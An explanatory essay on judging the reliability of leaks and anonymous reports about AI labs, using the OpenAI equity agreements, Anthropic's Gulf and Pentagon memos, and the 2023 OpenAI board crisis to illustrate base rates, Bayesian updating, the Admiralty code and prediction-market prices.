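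At this point readers had only Piper's summary. Altman soon confirmed its main point by apologising for the equity provision. Gizmodo quoted him as writing that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

The following Wednesday, Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and reproduced the most important ones. One was a separation letter, quoted on Hasnain's reading blog. Under its terms, people with vested units (OpenAI's form of equity) were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units.

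That sentence proves only part of Piper's first report. A release of claims is a promise not to sue, and many employers ask for one. The lifelong ban on criticism was in a separate agreement. According to Vox, employees who signed it received nothing in return except the equity they had already earned. A reader needs both documents to see that OpenAI made people choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise it.

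The documents also showed the pressure some people were under. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days instead of the 60 days in the letter. Two cases are too few to establish the company's usual practice.

Former employees supplied some of the papers and may have been angry with OpenAI. Their motives matter less than they would for private messages, because these were the company's own contracts and had the same legal effect whoever leaked them. A friendlier source might have added evidence that OpenAI never enforced the provision, but could not have changed what people had signed.

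Vox wrote that company documents signed by Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, complicated their claim that they hadn't known about the provision. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know.

A signature shows that someone approved a document, or at least let others use their name. It is weaker evidence that the person read and remembered each clause, since executives sign many long papers drafted by lawyers. Altman's "this" could also have meant either the provision itself or the way staff used it to pressure departing employees. His signature makes it harder to believe that he had no chance to learn of the provision, but it doesn't prove that he knew.

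The evidence about Kwon is stronger because he signed the separation letter, which stated the condition in one plain sentence. In a leaked message to employees, he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago". So some people at OpenAI knew about the problem weeks before the company apologised. The message doesn't show whether Altman was one of them.

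### Amodei's message about Gulf investment

On 20 July 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff on Slack that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quoted parts of the message, in which Amodei acknowledged that the money would probably enrich "dictators" and wrote, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it." He thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

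Amodei also gave a commercial reason. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*), and wrote that staying at the frontier of AI would be substantially harder without it.

Other outlets drew different conclusions from the same message. The American Bazaar called its tone cautious and quoted Amodei's remark, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* accused him of seeing dollar signs and ignoring his conscience. These articles all rely on one Slack message, so they count as one source for Anthropic's plans. A reader can ignore the commentary and compare the quotations, which are consistent with each other.

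The message is good evidence of a change in what Anthropic was willing to do. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the message with Amodei's earlier public argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Futurism added that Anthropic had turned down Saudi money the year before, and that Amodei had cited national security.

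The message can't show how reluctant Amodei was. A chief executive with serious doubts might write this way, and so might one who had already decided and wanted uneasy employees to accept it. Raising the strongest objection himself also gave him a defence if the message leaked, but readers can't tell from the excerpts whether he intended that. The excerpts also don't show whether any investor had agreed to anything.

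### Amodei's memo about the Pentagon deal

In its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude, its AI model, for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 26 February 2026, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

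The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said it would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

Within hours, Amodei sent his staff an angry memo. The Information published it in full on 4 March and summarised it in *TITV Breaking News* (2026). According to The Decoder, the memo was 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 employees.

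News outlets emphasised different parts of the memo. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presented it as criticism of the Trump administration. Nolan's (2026) headline was *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. Peers, in *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*, quoted Amodei's complaint that Altman had given Trump "dictator-style praise" and Anthropic had not.

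Even a two-word quotation could mislead. In its summary, The Information quoted Amodei as calling OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but The Decoder quoted the phrase as "80% safety theater", which is harsh but allows for some real protection. In a later court order, the phrase referred only to the deal's "safety layer". Readers of the full memo could check what Amodei was describing and how far he qualified it.

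On 5 March, Amodei (2026) confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the memo was genuine and that he had written it within a few hours of the announcements. He apologised for its tone, called it out of date and wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not identify any factual claim in it as false, so readers can't assume that he had withdrawn his accusation that much of what OpenAI and the department had told the public was "straight up lies".

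Amodei also wrote the apology for an audience. Anthropic still hoped for an agreement with the department and faced losing its military business. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* argued that the company was grovelling under pressure. Amodei may have exaggerated in the memo because he was angry and wanted to reassure his staff, and he may have been too mild in the apology because he wanted to calm the government. His real opinion could lie anywhere between the two, or he may have changed his mind during those six days.

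Nobody has publicly established who leaked the memo. Amodei denied that Anthropic had leaked it or told anyone else to, and said the company had no interest in making the dispute worse. This is plausible because the leak came while the two sides were still negotiating. But any of more than 2,000 people could have sent it to a reporter, perhaps because they admired what Amodei had written.

*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman himself shared one of his internal memos on social media to announce changes to the "rushed" deal, which made the memo a public statement rather than a leak.

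### What officials told reporters about Anthropic

Government officials were talking to reporters too. In January and February, news outlets described both sides' negotiating positions, citing "people familiar with the matter". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, and expressed displeasure about public statements by "senior administration officials". Newspapers often use that phrase for officials they have agreed not to name. If the department's leaders had approved those statements, then one side in a contract negotiation had planted them.

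Some unnamed sources disclosed military activity. The Wall Street Journal and Axios reported that the armed forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to a news agency article carried by Space War. Other officials attacked Anthropic openly. The Information reported that Michael called Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex" on X, where readers at least knew who was making the accusation and what he wanted from the company.

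Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the litigation made it possible to compare the government's main claims with its own records. Michael had made several of those claims in a four-page memo dated 2 March, which the department used to justify the designation.

| What the department or Michael claimed | What Anthropic said | What the court record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | It could not access, alter or shut down a model after deployment | The government offered no evidence against this. Michael repeated the claim on 17 March but left it out of his next declaration, a week later |
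| Anthropic demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions | Such decisions belong to the military | Michael said he meant an offer to allow exceptions to the two limits if the department called for permission |
| Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of Claude during active operations | It had no objection to that use | An unnamed executive made a comment to a software supplier. The record doesn't explain the concern, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the use |
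| The department was not negotiating with Anthropic | The two sides had been having productive conversations | On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" |

The claim about an approval role shows how a real event can become a misleading accusation. By Michael's own account, Anthropic offered at a meeting on 4 December 2025 to consider exceptions to its limits. The offer made those limits more flexible, but he described it as a demand for control over operations. Someone who heard only his version would have been unlikely to guess what Anthropic had proposed.

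The two statements about negotiations may both have been true when the men made them, since the talks could have collapsed in between. Michael sent his email on the morning of 4 March, The Information published the leaked memo that day, and Fortune reported his denial on 6 March.

The dates also make Amodei's leaked memo poor evidence of why the department made the designation, though it can show what he thought of the department. The government cited the memo in court, but Hegseth had signed the formal decision on 3 March, a day before The Information published the memo. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that officials knew about it before then.

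Michael's writings, like Amodei's, have to be judged with their audience in mind. On 2 March he described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo supporting a decision that Hegseth had already announced. Two days later he sent the company an optimistic email. Lin thought the email was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had been punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Lin replied that officials could have planned to punish the company in public and then quietly make a deal.

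On 27 August Lin ruled that the government's measures were unlawful, partly because they were retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a designation made under a different law. In *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Stanciuc (2026) quoted the court's finding of "ample support". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

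Readers who rely on summaries can get even a published ruling wrong. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Karen Henderson dissented because Anthropic fell within the legal definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary probably omits the word "not". The opinion itself is a safer source for citing her reasoning.

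The appeals court judges decided that Hegseth had acted within his authority when he weighed the risks of a new technology. Their ruling does not establish that Anthropic planned to sabotage anything. It also does not revive the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, which the government had stopped defending in the California case.

The motive for the designation is still disputed, even though the documents reveal more about it than leaked papers usually do. Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons, so the company's public statements were clearly part of the department's stated case. Lin inferred from the timing, the officials' language and the weakness of the other explanations that those statements were the main reason. Her inference is well supported, but it goes beyond anything Michael or Hegseth wrote.

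## Putting a probability on a report

Checking the attribution, motives and documents behind a report seldom proves it true or false, so anyone who has to act on it needs to estimate how likely it is to be true. The estimate can start with the base rate, which is how often similar reports have turned out to be true. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI labs. The best-measured base rate for insider business news comes from newspaper stories about company takeovers.

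### How often merger rumours came true

*Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) examined 2,142 articles about 501 merger rumours from 2000 to 2011. A public bid for the company followed within a year for 167 of the rumours, or 33 percent.

Most of the articles repeated earlier ones, so the two researchers looked for the first report of each rumour and counted it once. They searched a news database for stories in the 33 largest US newspapers that combined words such as "takeover" with words such as "rumor" or "talks". Then they traced the citations back to the original story and checked the week before it for earlier reports.

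They called a rumour accurate if somebody made a public bid within a year, whether or not the deal went through. They rejected the literal definition, under which a story is accurate if anyone at all was discussing a merger, because that would show only that the reporter had not invented it. They acknowledged that their definition counts a story as inaccurate if a newspaper correctly reported advanced talks between two companies and the talks then collapsed. The 33 percent is therefore the share of rumours that were followed by a bid within a year. The share that correctly described what was going on at the time was probably higher.

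The figure also depends on how much a story has to get right. Ahern and Sosyura found that 15.8 percent of the rumours came true within a month, 15 percent named the right bidder, and 8.4 percent did both.

### What made a rumour more reliable

Takeover rumours were less likely to come true for larger companies and for famous ones. The odds of a bid were 1.65 times as high for a company without a highly valuable brand as for a company with one. This is probably because newspapers will print a weaker rumour if many readers care about the company. In 1993 the Seattle Times reported on its front page that General Electric might buy Boeing, the area's best-known employer. No bid came. One reader complained in a letter that the newspaper had put the story there only to sell copies, and said it seemed to have worked because the newspaper box outside the gate at work was empty.

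Reporters were more accurate if they were older, had studied journalism or specialised in the company's industry. The size and age of the newspaper made no measurable difference. Some reporters did much better than average, such as Dennis Berman of the Wall Street Journal, who was right about 15 of his 24 rumours. *Rumors, accuracy and the M&A beat* (Roush, 2014) also lists accuracy rates of 80 percent for Bloomberg and 16.7 percent for the Los Angeles Times. But the third most prolific outlet published only 38 of the rumours, so Bloomberg's rate is based on at most 38 stories.

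Rumours were also more likely to come true if the article gave a price, listed possible bidders or said that talks were already under way, and less likely if it used many hedging words, such as "maybe" and "appears". In lab news, "The directors offered him a seat on a new board on Saturday night" likewise deserves more belief than "the directors may be open to some kind of compromise", if the reports are otherwise alike.

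Surprisingly, the study found no relationship between anonymity and accuracy, although share prices rose more when the source was anonymous. But about 92 percent of the rumours came from anonymous sources, leaving few named ones for comparison, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Rumours that more outlets covered on the first day were also more accurate, which seems to contradict the advice to ignore repetition. However, some of those outlets may have had their own sources, and editors may be quicker to pick up a story that looks solid.

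### Why the 33 percent does not carry over

OpenAI is one of the best-known companies in the world, so a rumour about it resembles the less reliable group in the study. If the odds for a typical merger rumour are 1 to 2, dividing them by 1.65 gives a probability of about 23 percent. But merger rumours differ from reports about labs in several ways, so it would be a mistake to use that number for a report about a lab.

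A merger rumour is mostly a forecast, and about half of those in the study were pure speculation. Many reports about labs describe something that has already happened, such as a vote or a resignation, so later events can't make them false. But a takeover bid always becomes public, while outsiders may never learn why a board acted or whether a model was safe, and nobody can calculate an accuracy rate for claims that are never settled. People who spread merger rumours may also hope to profit from a jump in the share price, a less common motive in a dispute over who runs a lab.

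Later research has not established what share of leaks are true. The Eurosystem study by Ehrmann and colleagues instead measured whether leaks moved market rates towards the central bank's eventual decision. An official who follows a few labs could start a private count by recording each claim, its date and its sourcing, and later whether it proved correct. A precise estimate would take a long time, because even if 20 out of 30 reports proved correct, the underlying rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 81 percent.

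The 33 percent base rate applies to rumours that a newspaper had already published, so a reader who starts from it and then raises the estimate because a newspaper published the rumour counts the same evidence twice. The reader can avoid this by starting from the base rate and adjusting only for what makes this report better or worse than average. Alternatively, the reader can start from how likely the claim seemed before the report appeared, and then ask how much the report should change that estimate.

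### Bayes' rule in odds form

The second method uses Bayes' rule. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described how he and other CIA analysts tested it on intelligence questions. They used the version

R = P × L

where P is the odds in favour of a claim before the new evidence, L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false, and R is the revised odds. In Zlotnick's example, if troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is coming as when it isn't, the ratio for a report of troop movements is 2.

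Suppose a newspaper, citing one unnamed person, reports that a lab's board has agreed to resign. Before seeing the report, a reader put the probability of this at 0.2, so the odds were 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

Suppose also that the source would gain from the claim. The source might advise the chief executive the board has just dismissed, and hope the story will make the directors feel they have already lost. The reader guesses that such a person would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so the revised odds are 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45, which is a probability of 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31.

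Now suppose the source is an office administrator who has seen the agreement and doesn't care who wins. This person would also make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true, but only 0.1 if it were false. The ratio is 9, the revised odds are 2.25, and the probability is 0.69.

Both sources are equally likely to report a real agreement. The results differ only because one source is more likely to report an agreement that doesn't exist, a possibility readers seldom consider.

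It also doesn't matter if a source was unlikely to speak. A director who would be embarrassed by the agreement might admit it with probability 0.3 if it existed, and invent it with probability 0.02 if it did not. The ratio is 15, which raises the probability that the agreement exists to 0.79.

All these inputs are judgements, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. The table shows how much the answer changes. Each column assumes a different probability that the source would make the claim if it were false, and every column assumes a probability of 0.9 that the source would make it if it were true.

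| Probability before the report | 0.7 if false (ratio 1.3) | 0.5 if false (ratio 1.8) | 0.3 if false (ratio 3) | 0.1 if false (ratio 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

When a source gains from the claim, the reader's initial probability matters at least as much as the source. If two readers agree on a likelihood ratio of 1.8, one who starts at 0.1 ends at 0.17, and one who starts at 0.4 ends at 0.55. For a minister, "probably not, but it could easily be true" is a fair summary of the middle of the table, while "31 percent" would be misleading. The table also helps show what to find out next. If the answer depends mainly on whether the source had something to gain, it is worth rereading the attribution before looking for more articles.

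Critics of the method at the CIA objected that analysts would never agree on exact numbers. Its supporters replied that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but the disagreement is harder to see. That reply is convincing, but writing down a number doesn't improve the judgement behind it.

### Three outlets, one source

Suppose two more outlets now carry the story of the board's resignation. A reader who treats all three reports as independent multiplies the odds by 1.8 three times, which raises them from 0.25 to about 1.46, a probability of 0.59.

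If the two later outlets only repeated the first, the probability is still 0.31. They would have repeated the story whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio for each report is 1.

A reader who traces the citations often still can't tell whether the later outlets had their own sources. Suppose each outlet has an even chance of having its own source, and any new source would also gain from the claim. If the claim is true, the probability of seeing each extra report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.95. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. The ratio for each extra report is then about 1.27, and the final probability is 0.42. A reader who is unsure can therefore give the extra reports partial weight.

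Independent sources can be very strong evidence when they agree on something specific. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services use human sources, describes two people who each guess a seven-digit code with no confidence. If both give the same number, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million. But the analyst first has to rule out a shared origin, such as a taxi company's well-known phone number. If two insiders separately name the same obscure clause in a settlement, either the clause exists or they heard about it from the same place. If both only say that "talks are going well", their agreement is very weak evidence, because both could easily say that without knowing anything.

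A second-hand account should get a lower ratio than a first-hand one. The same essay treats reliability as the share of information that survives each step, and multiplies those shares together. If one person accurately passes on half of what happened, and a careful colleague repeats 90 percent of that, 45 percent survives. A reporter who speaks only to the colleague can't recover what the first person lost, however careful the colleague is.

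### Where the calculation can mislead

Zlotnick's group ran into several problems that also affect news about labs.

Evidence about a changing situation goes out of date. According to Fortune's (2023) running timeline, The Verge reported on Saturday 18 November 2023 that OpenAI's board had agreed "in principle" to resign and bring Sam Altman back. A report like that might be good evidence of where the talks stood on Saturday afternoon but poor evidence of where they stood on Sunday night, so readers should give it less weight as the negotiations continue.

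Some evidence can affect the outcome it is used to predict. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing missiles in Cuba, hoping the warnings would stop the shipments. An analyst who overlooked that effect might have raised the odds of missiles, reasoning only that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were on the way. A leak that a board is about to resign can also affect the outcome, because it may persuade employees that the directors have lost, or make the directors angry enough to stay. For this kind of evidence, Zlotnick recommended asking directly what the odds would be now if they had been even before the report.

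A claim may also be false in more than one way. If a source says the board has agreed to resign, the board may in fact be refusing to discuss it, or it may be negotiating its departure without having settled the terms. If earlier reports have shown that negotiations are under way, only the second possibility is realistic, and someone close to the talks could easily mistake an offer for an agreement. The probability that a source would make the claim even if it were false might then be 0.7, which lowers the answer in the example from 0.31 to 0.24.

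Zlotnick thought the hardest problem was that analysts judge a source partly by whether they like its conclusion. In 1962 some analysts doubted Cuban refugees who reported seeing missiles, perhaps because the analysts thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish. Similarly, a reader who has already decided that a lab's chief executive is honest will tend to see every critical source as biased. The reader's low starting probability for the criticism then counts twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihood ratio. Writing down a view of the source before reading the claim can help, as can asking how credible the same source would seem if it had claimed the opposite.

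### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have a simpler system, the Admiralty code, that tries to keep these two judgements apart. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
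|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A newspaper reader would have to give almost every unnamed source an F, because the reader can't look up what the source has said before. The reader can instead grade the reporter, whose record is public. But a reporter who is usually right may be relying on a new source.

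A source's good record can mislead even when the reader knows who the source is. *From Unreliable Sources* warns that an adversary may supply many true but unimportant facts before telling one damaging lie. If an executive has given a reporter twenty correct launch dates, that shows the executive knows the launch schedule, but it is little evidence of whether their account of a rival's dismissal is fair.

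Researchers have repeatedly found that people use the code inconsistently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier studies in which analysts mostly gave matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, and seemed to grade the information by their opinion of the source. B2 is reportedly the most common grade, perhaps because it sounds positive without committing the analyst to much. In a 1975 study, Samet gave US Army captains graded reports about two camps and asked them which camp was more likely to be attacked and what probability they would put on each grade. In about a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the captains' choices or favoured neither camp.

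Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public to rate the same grades twice. An earlier experiment had suggested that people were more consistent when the letter and the number agreed. That pattern disappeared with a different way of scoring consistency, and the evidence is now inconclusive. The public's answers broadly resembled the analysts', so experience with intelligence work may not help much with this task.

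The wording of the question also affected the answers. The analysts rated E1 (an unreliable source with credible information) slightly above A5 (a reliable source with improbable information) when judging how likely a report was to be accurate, but well below it when judging how trustworthy the information was. Two officials could therefore rank the same pair of reports in opposite orders if one asked whether each was accurate and the other asked whether it could be trusted.

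*From Unreliable Sources* makes the more basic criticism that the code never combines its two grades. In Bayesian terms, the number is roughly the prior and the letter roughly the likelihood ratio. An analyst might record the administrator's claim about the board as B4, meaning a usually reliable source and a doubtful claim. The code has no rule for turning B4 into a probability, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.69 for this claim. The code is still useful as a reminder to make both judgements, and is quicker than arithmetic when dozens of reports arrive in a day.

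### How betting prices moved in November 2023

Prediction markets let people bet on future events, so their prices give a rough probability that anyone can look up. On Polymarket, where traders bet with cryptocurrency, one contract paid a dollar if Altman was OpenAI's chief executive again by the end of 2023. The prices below come from three CoinDesk articles published during the crisis in 2023: *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters*, *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* and *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement*. The last price is an estimate based on two traders' profits.

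| Time | Price of "Yes" | News at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| After Sunday 19 November | 10 cents | Bloomberg reported that Emmett Shear would be chief executive |
| Monday, around midday | 18 cents | Employees were threatening to leave |
| Monday afternoon | 48 to 53 cents | The revolt continued |
| Late Monday | 55 cents | Bloomberg reported intensive talks to reunite the company |
| Wednesday 22 November | about 98 cents | OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return |

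Between the first price and the fourth, the odds of a return rose elevenfold. The employees' open letter, which anybody could read, explains most of that rise better than the Bloomberg report about the talks does. CoinDesk linked the report to the market's last change of direction, but the price had already reached about 50 cents that afternoon. Unless the price fell again in between, the report multiplied the odds by only about 1.2. Insider reporting had its clearest effect on Sunday, when the news of Shear's appointment made a return unlikely after it had been likely.

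The event priced at 10 cents happened, but one outcome can't show that the price was wrong, since events with a 10 percent probability happen one time in ten. The market was also small, with 225 traders in this contract according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data.

Larger markets have their own weaknesses. In the merger study, share prices rose by almost 7 percent on the day of a rumour that later came true and by 3 percent for one that did not, so investors could partly tell the two apart. But the average price fell back by 1.4 percent over the next ten days, which suggests that they had believed the rumours too readily. Weiss (2023) reported in *Worldcoin’s price seesaws as saga of former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman consumes* that the price of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency linked to another of Altman's ventures, also swung with the news about OpenAI. That price is even harder to turn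 into a probability because it depended on much more than Altman's job.

Traders read the same leaks as everyone else, so a market price is not a separate source. A reader who raises an estimate because of a Bloomberg report, and again because the report moved the market, has counted one source twice.

The terms of a bet can be more useful than its price, because people have to define the claim to write them. Another Polymarket contract, with only 45 traders, was a bet on whether OpenAI's board would be out by 26 November. According to Struct, "Yes" required all four directors to resign or be replaced. Three left the board under the agreement with Altman, but Adam D'Angelo stayed. Many people would say the forecast "the board will resign" came roughly true, but the condition for "Yes" was not met. A reader should settle such details before choosing a probability, because otherwise almost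 any outcome can seem to confirm the forecast.

Motives are much harder to bet on. On Manifold, a site that uses play money, users traded heavily on why the board had dismissed Altman. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes how they added so many overlapping answers that the prices became almost meaningless. "For being dishonest" competed with "for being manipulative", although both could be true. The leading answers eventually gave much the same explanation, that the directors thought Altman had manipulated them to remove Helen Toner. A second market offered mutually exclusive answers and let its creator divide the credit between several causes, which suits a decision that four people made together. Traders did better on the Q* story. Within two weeks of the Reuters article, they thought that Q* existed, was not a breakthrough and had played no part in the dismissal.

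## Testing the method: the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Sworn testimony and court exhibits now let outsiders check much of what the press reported during the five days in November 2023 when Sam Altman was out as OpenAI's chief executive. Reporters got most of the events right but did much worse at explaining why the board had acted. The explanation that has held up best is the vague one the directors gave on the first day.

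### The later record

Elon Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. The excerpts in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* cover the memo he sent to other directors, the days after Altman's dismissal and his own financial ties to OpenAI. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Mira Murati, Helen Toner and other central figures. The trial followed in April and May. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) reviewed the exhibits about Murati, including 78 text messages she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours.

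The table compares some of the week's most prominent claims with this evidence. Several come from posts on X by Kara Swisher, a technology journalist with many sources among Silicon Valley executives. Another comes from Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in OpenAI. He blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously. The last column shows roughly how long it took for the public to get good evidence about each claim.

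| Claim | Outlet and date | Attribution | Later evidence | Verdict | Time until known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The directors no longer trusted what Altman told them | OpenAI's announcement, 17 November | The board | Sutskever's memo, and testimony from him and Toner | Borne out as the board's motive | Six months for examples, two and a half years for testimony |
| They acted because of AI safety | Swisher, 17 November | Unnamed sources | Toner said it was about trust, but some of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety procedures | Mostly contradicted | Three weeks |
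| Altman was commercialising too fast | Swisher, 17 November | Unnamed sources | Colleagues did complain about the pace, but Toner and Sutskever gave other reasons | Mostly contradicted | Two and a half years |
| Effective altruists staged a coup | Khosla in The Information, 20 November | Khosla, by name | Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year, and had once supported removing Toner too | Contradicted as the main explanation | Two years |
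| Sutskever led the removal | Swisher, 17 November | Unnamed sources | He wrote the memo, but Murati supplied most of its screenshots | Borne out, but incomplete | Four months |
| Murati was loyal to Altman | Many outlets, 20 November | Her posts and her signature on the employees' letter | She had complained about him to directors before the vote | Contradicted for the period before the vote | Four months |
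| The board had agreed in principle to resign | The Verge, 18 November | "A source close to Altman" | Texts show talks about his return, but no settled agreement | Still disputed | Two and a half years |
| The board approached Anthropic about a merger | The Information and Reuters, 20–21 November | In Reuters, two people "briefed on the matter" | Sutskever described a call with Anthropic's leaders | Talks borne out, first approach still disputed | Two years |

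Prominent claims are not a random sample, so the share that held up can't serve as a base rate.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

The evidence that the directors had lost trust in Altman includes documents written before the dismissal, so they can't have been created afterwards to justify it. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying and setting his executives against each other, and Sutskever testified that he thought the right response was "termination". Murati had listed some of her complaints more than a year earlier in a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman.

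This is strong evidence of what the directors believed, but weaker evidence that Altman had deceived them. Most of it comes from people who took part in his removal and may want to defend what they did. A reader who accepts the board's account of its motive still has to examine each accusation separately.

Some of the accusations are specific enough to check. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Marcus transcribes her remarks in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives an example from the winter of 2022, when Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The committee's records could confirm or refute this.

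These examples also help explain why the press had trouble deciding whether the dismissal was about safety, since the issues of safety and honesty partly overlapped. In December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal had been about trust and not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. That can be reconciled with what she said on the podcast five months later. If Altman misinformed the board about safety procedures, the directors could have stopped trusting him without thinking that any particular model was dangerous.

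Within three days, readers had good reason to doubt the safety explanation. On Monday 20 November Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote publicly that he had asked about the board's reasoning before he took the job. He said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he would not have accepted the job without their support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Shear had a motive to say this because he wanted to calm employees and customers, but he spoke under his own name, he had talked to the directors, and any of them could have contradicted him.

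OpenAI's executives offered a milder explanation. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* includes a headline from Saturday 18 November about an internal memo that blamed a "breakdown in communication". The memo was right that trust between Altman and the board had failed, but that phrase left open whether anyone was at fault, while the directors blamed Altman.

The theory about commercial pace also had some basis. In her 2022 document, Murati complained that OpenAI tried to do everything, and quickly. She wrote that its most frequently cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had said it didn't matter how the company made it. An employee who told a reporter that executives were fighting over commercial pressure would have been telling the truth. The mistake was to assume that the board had dismissed Altman because of that conflict. Murati testified that her own concerns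 were "completely management related", according to Field.

The theory that effective altruists staged a coup has lasted longer, and OpenAI's lawyer seemed to be exploring it in Sutskever's deposition. She asked whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement, and whether its former leader Holden Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed the marriage and said he had "vague knowledge" of Toner's link. Readers of a transcript can easily remember a lawyer's questions as evidence, which they are not.

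The rest of his testimony fits the theory badly. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and in 2023 he had not often dealt with Toner or Tasha McCauley before the discussions that led to it. In October 2023 Toner published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic. He considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. So the director who pressed for Altman's dismissal was hardly a loyal member of Toner's faction. Toner's and McCauley's beliefs may still have affected how seriously they took his accusations, but that is much harder to establish.

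The New York Times came closer than most outlets to explaining the crisis. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, called its article the first he had seen that offered "a glimmer of an explanation". The article reported that the directors had failed to fill the board's empty seats, a detail that might have seemed dull in November 2023. The departures that left those seats empty help explain why the board acted when it did, because they had given Sutskever the majority he was waiting for.

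### Murati's two roles

Swisher correctly reported on the first evening that Sutskever was at the centre of the dismissal, but her report left out the person who had supplied much of his evidence.

Sutskever sent his memo to the board's three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, in a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions about his removal "disappear". Sutskever testified that the three directors, or perhaps only D'Angelo, had asked for supporting screenshots, and that most or all of the ones he used came from Murati. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman.

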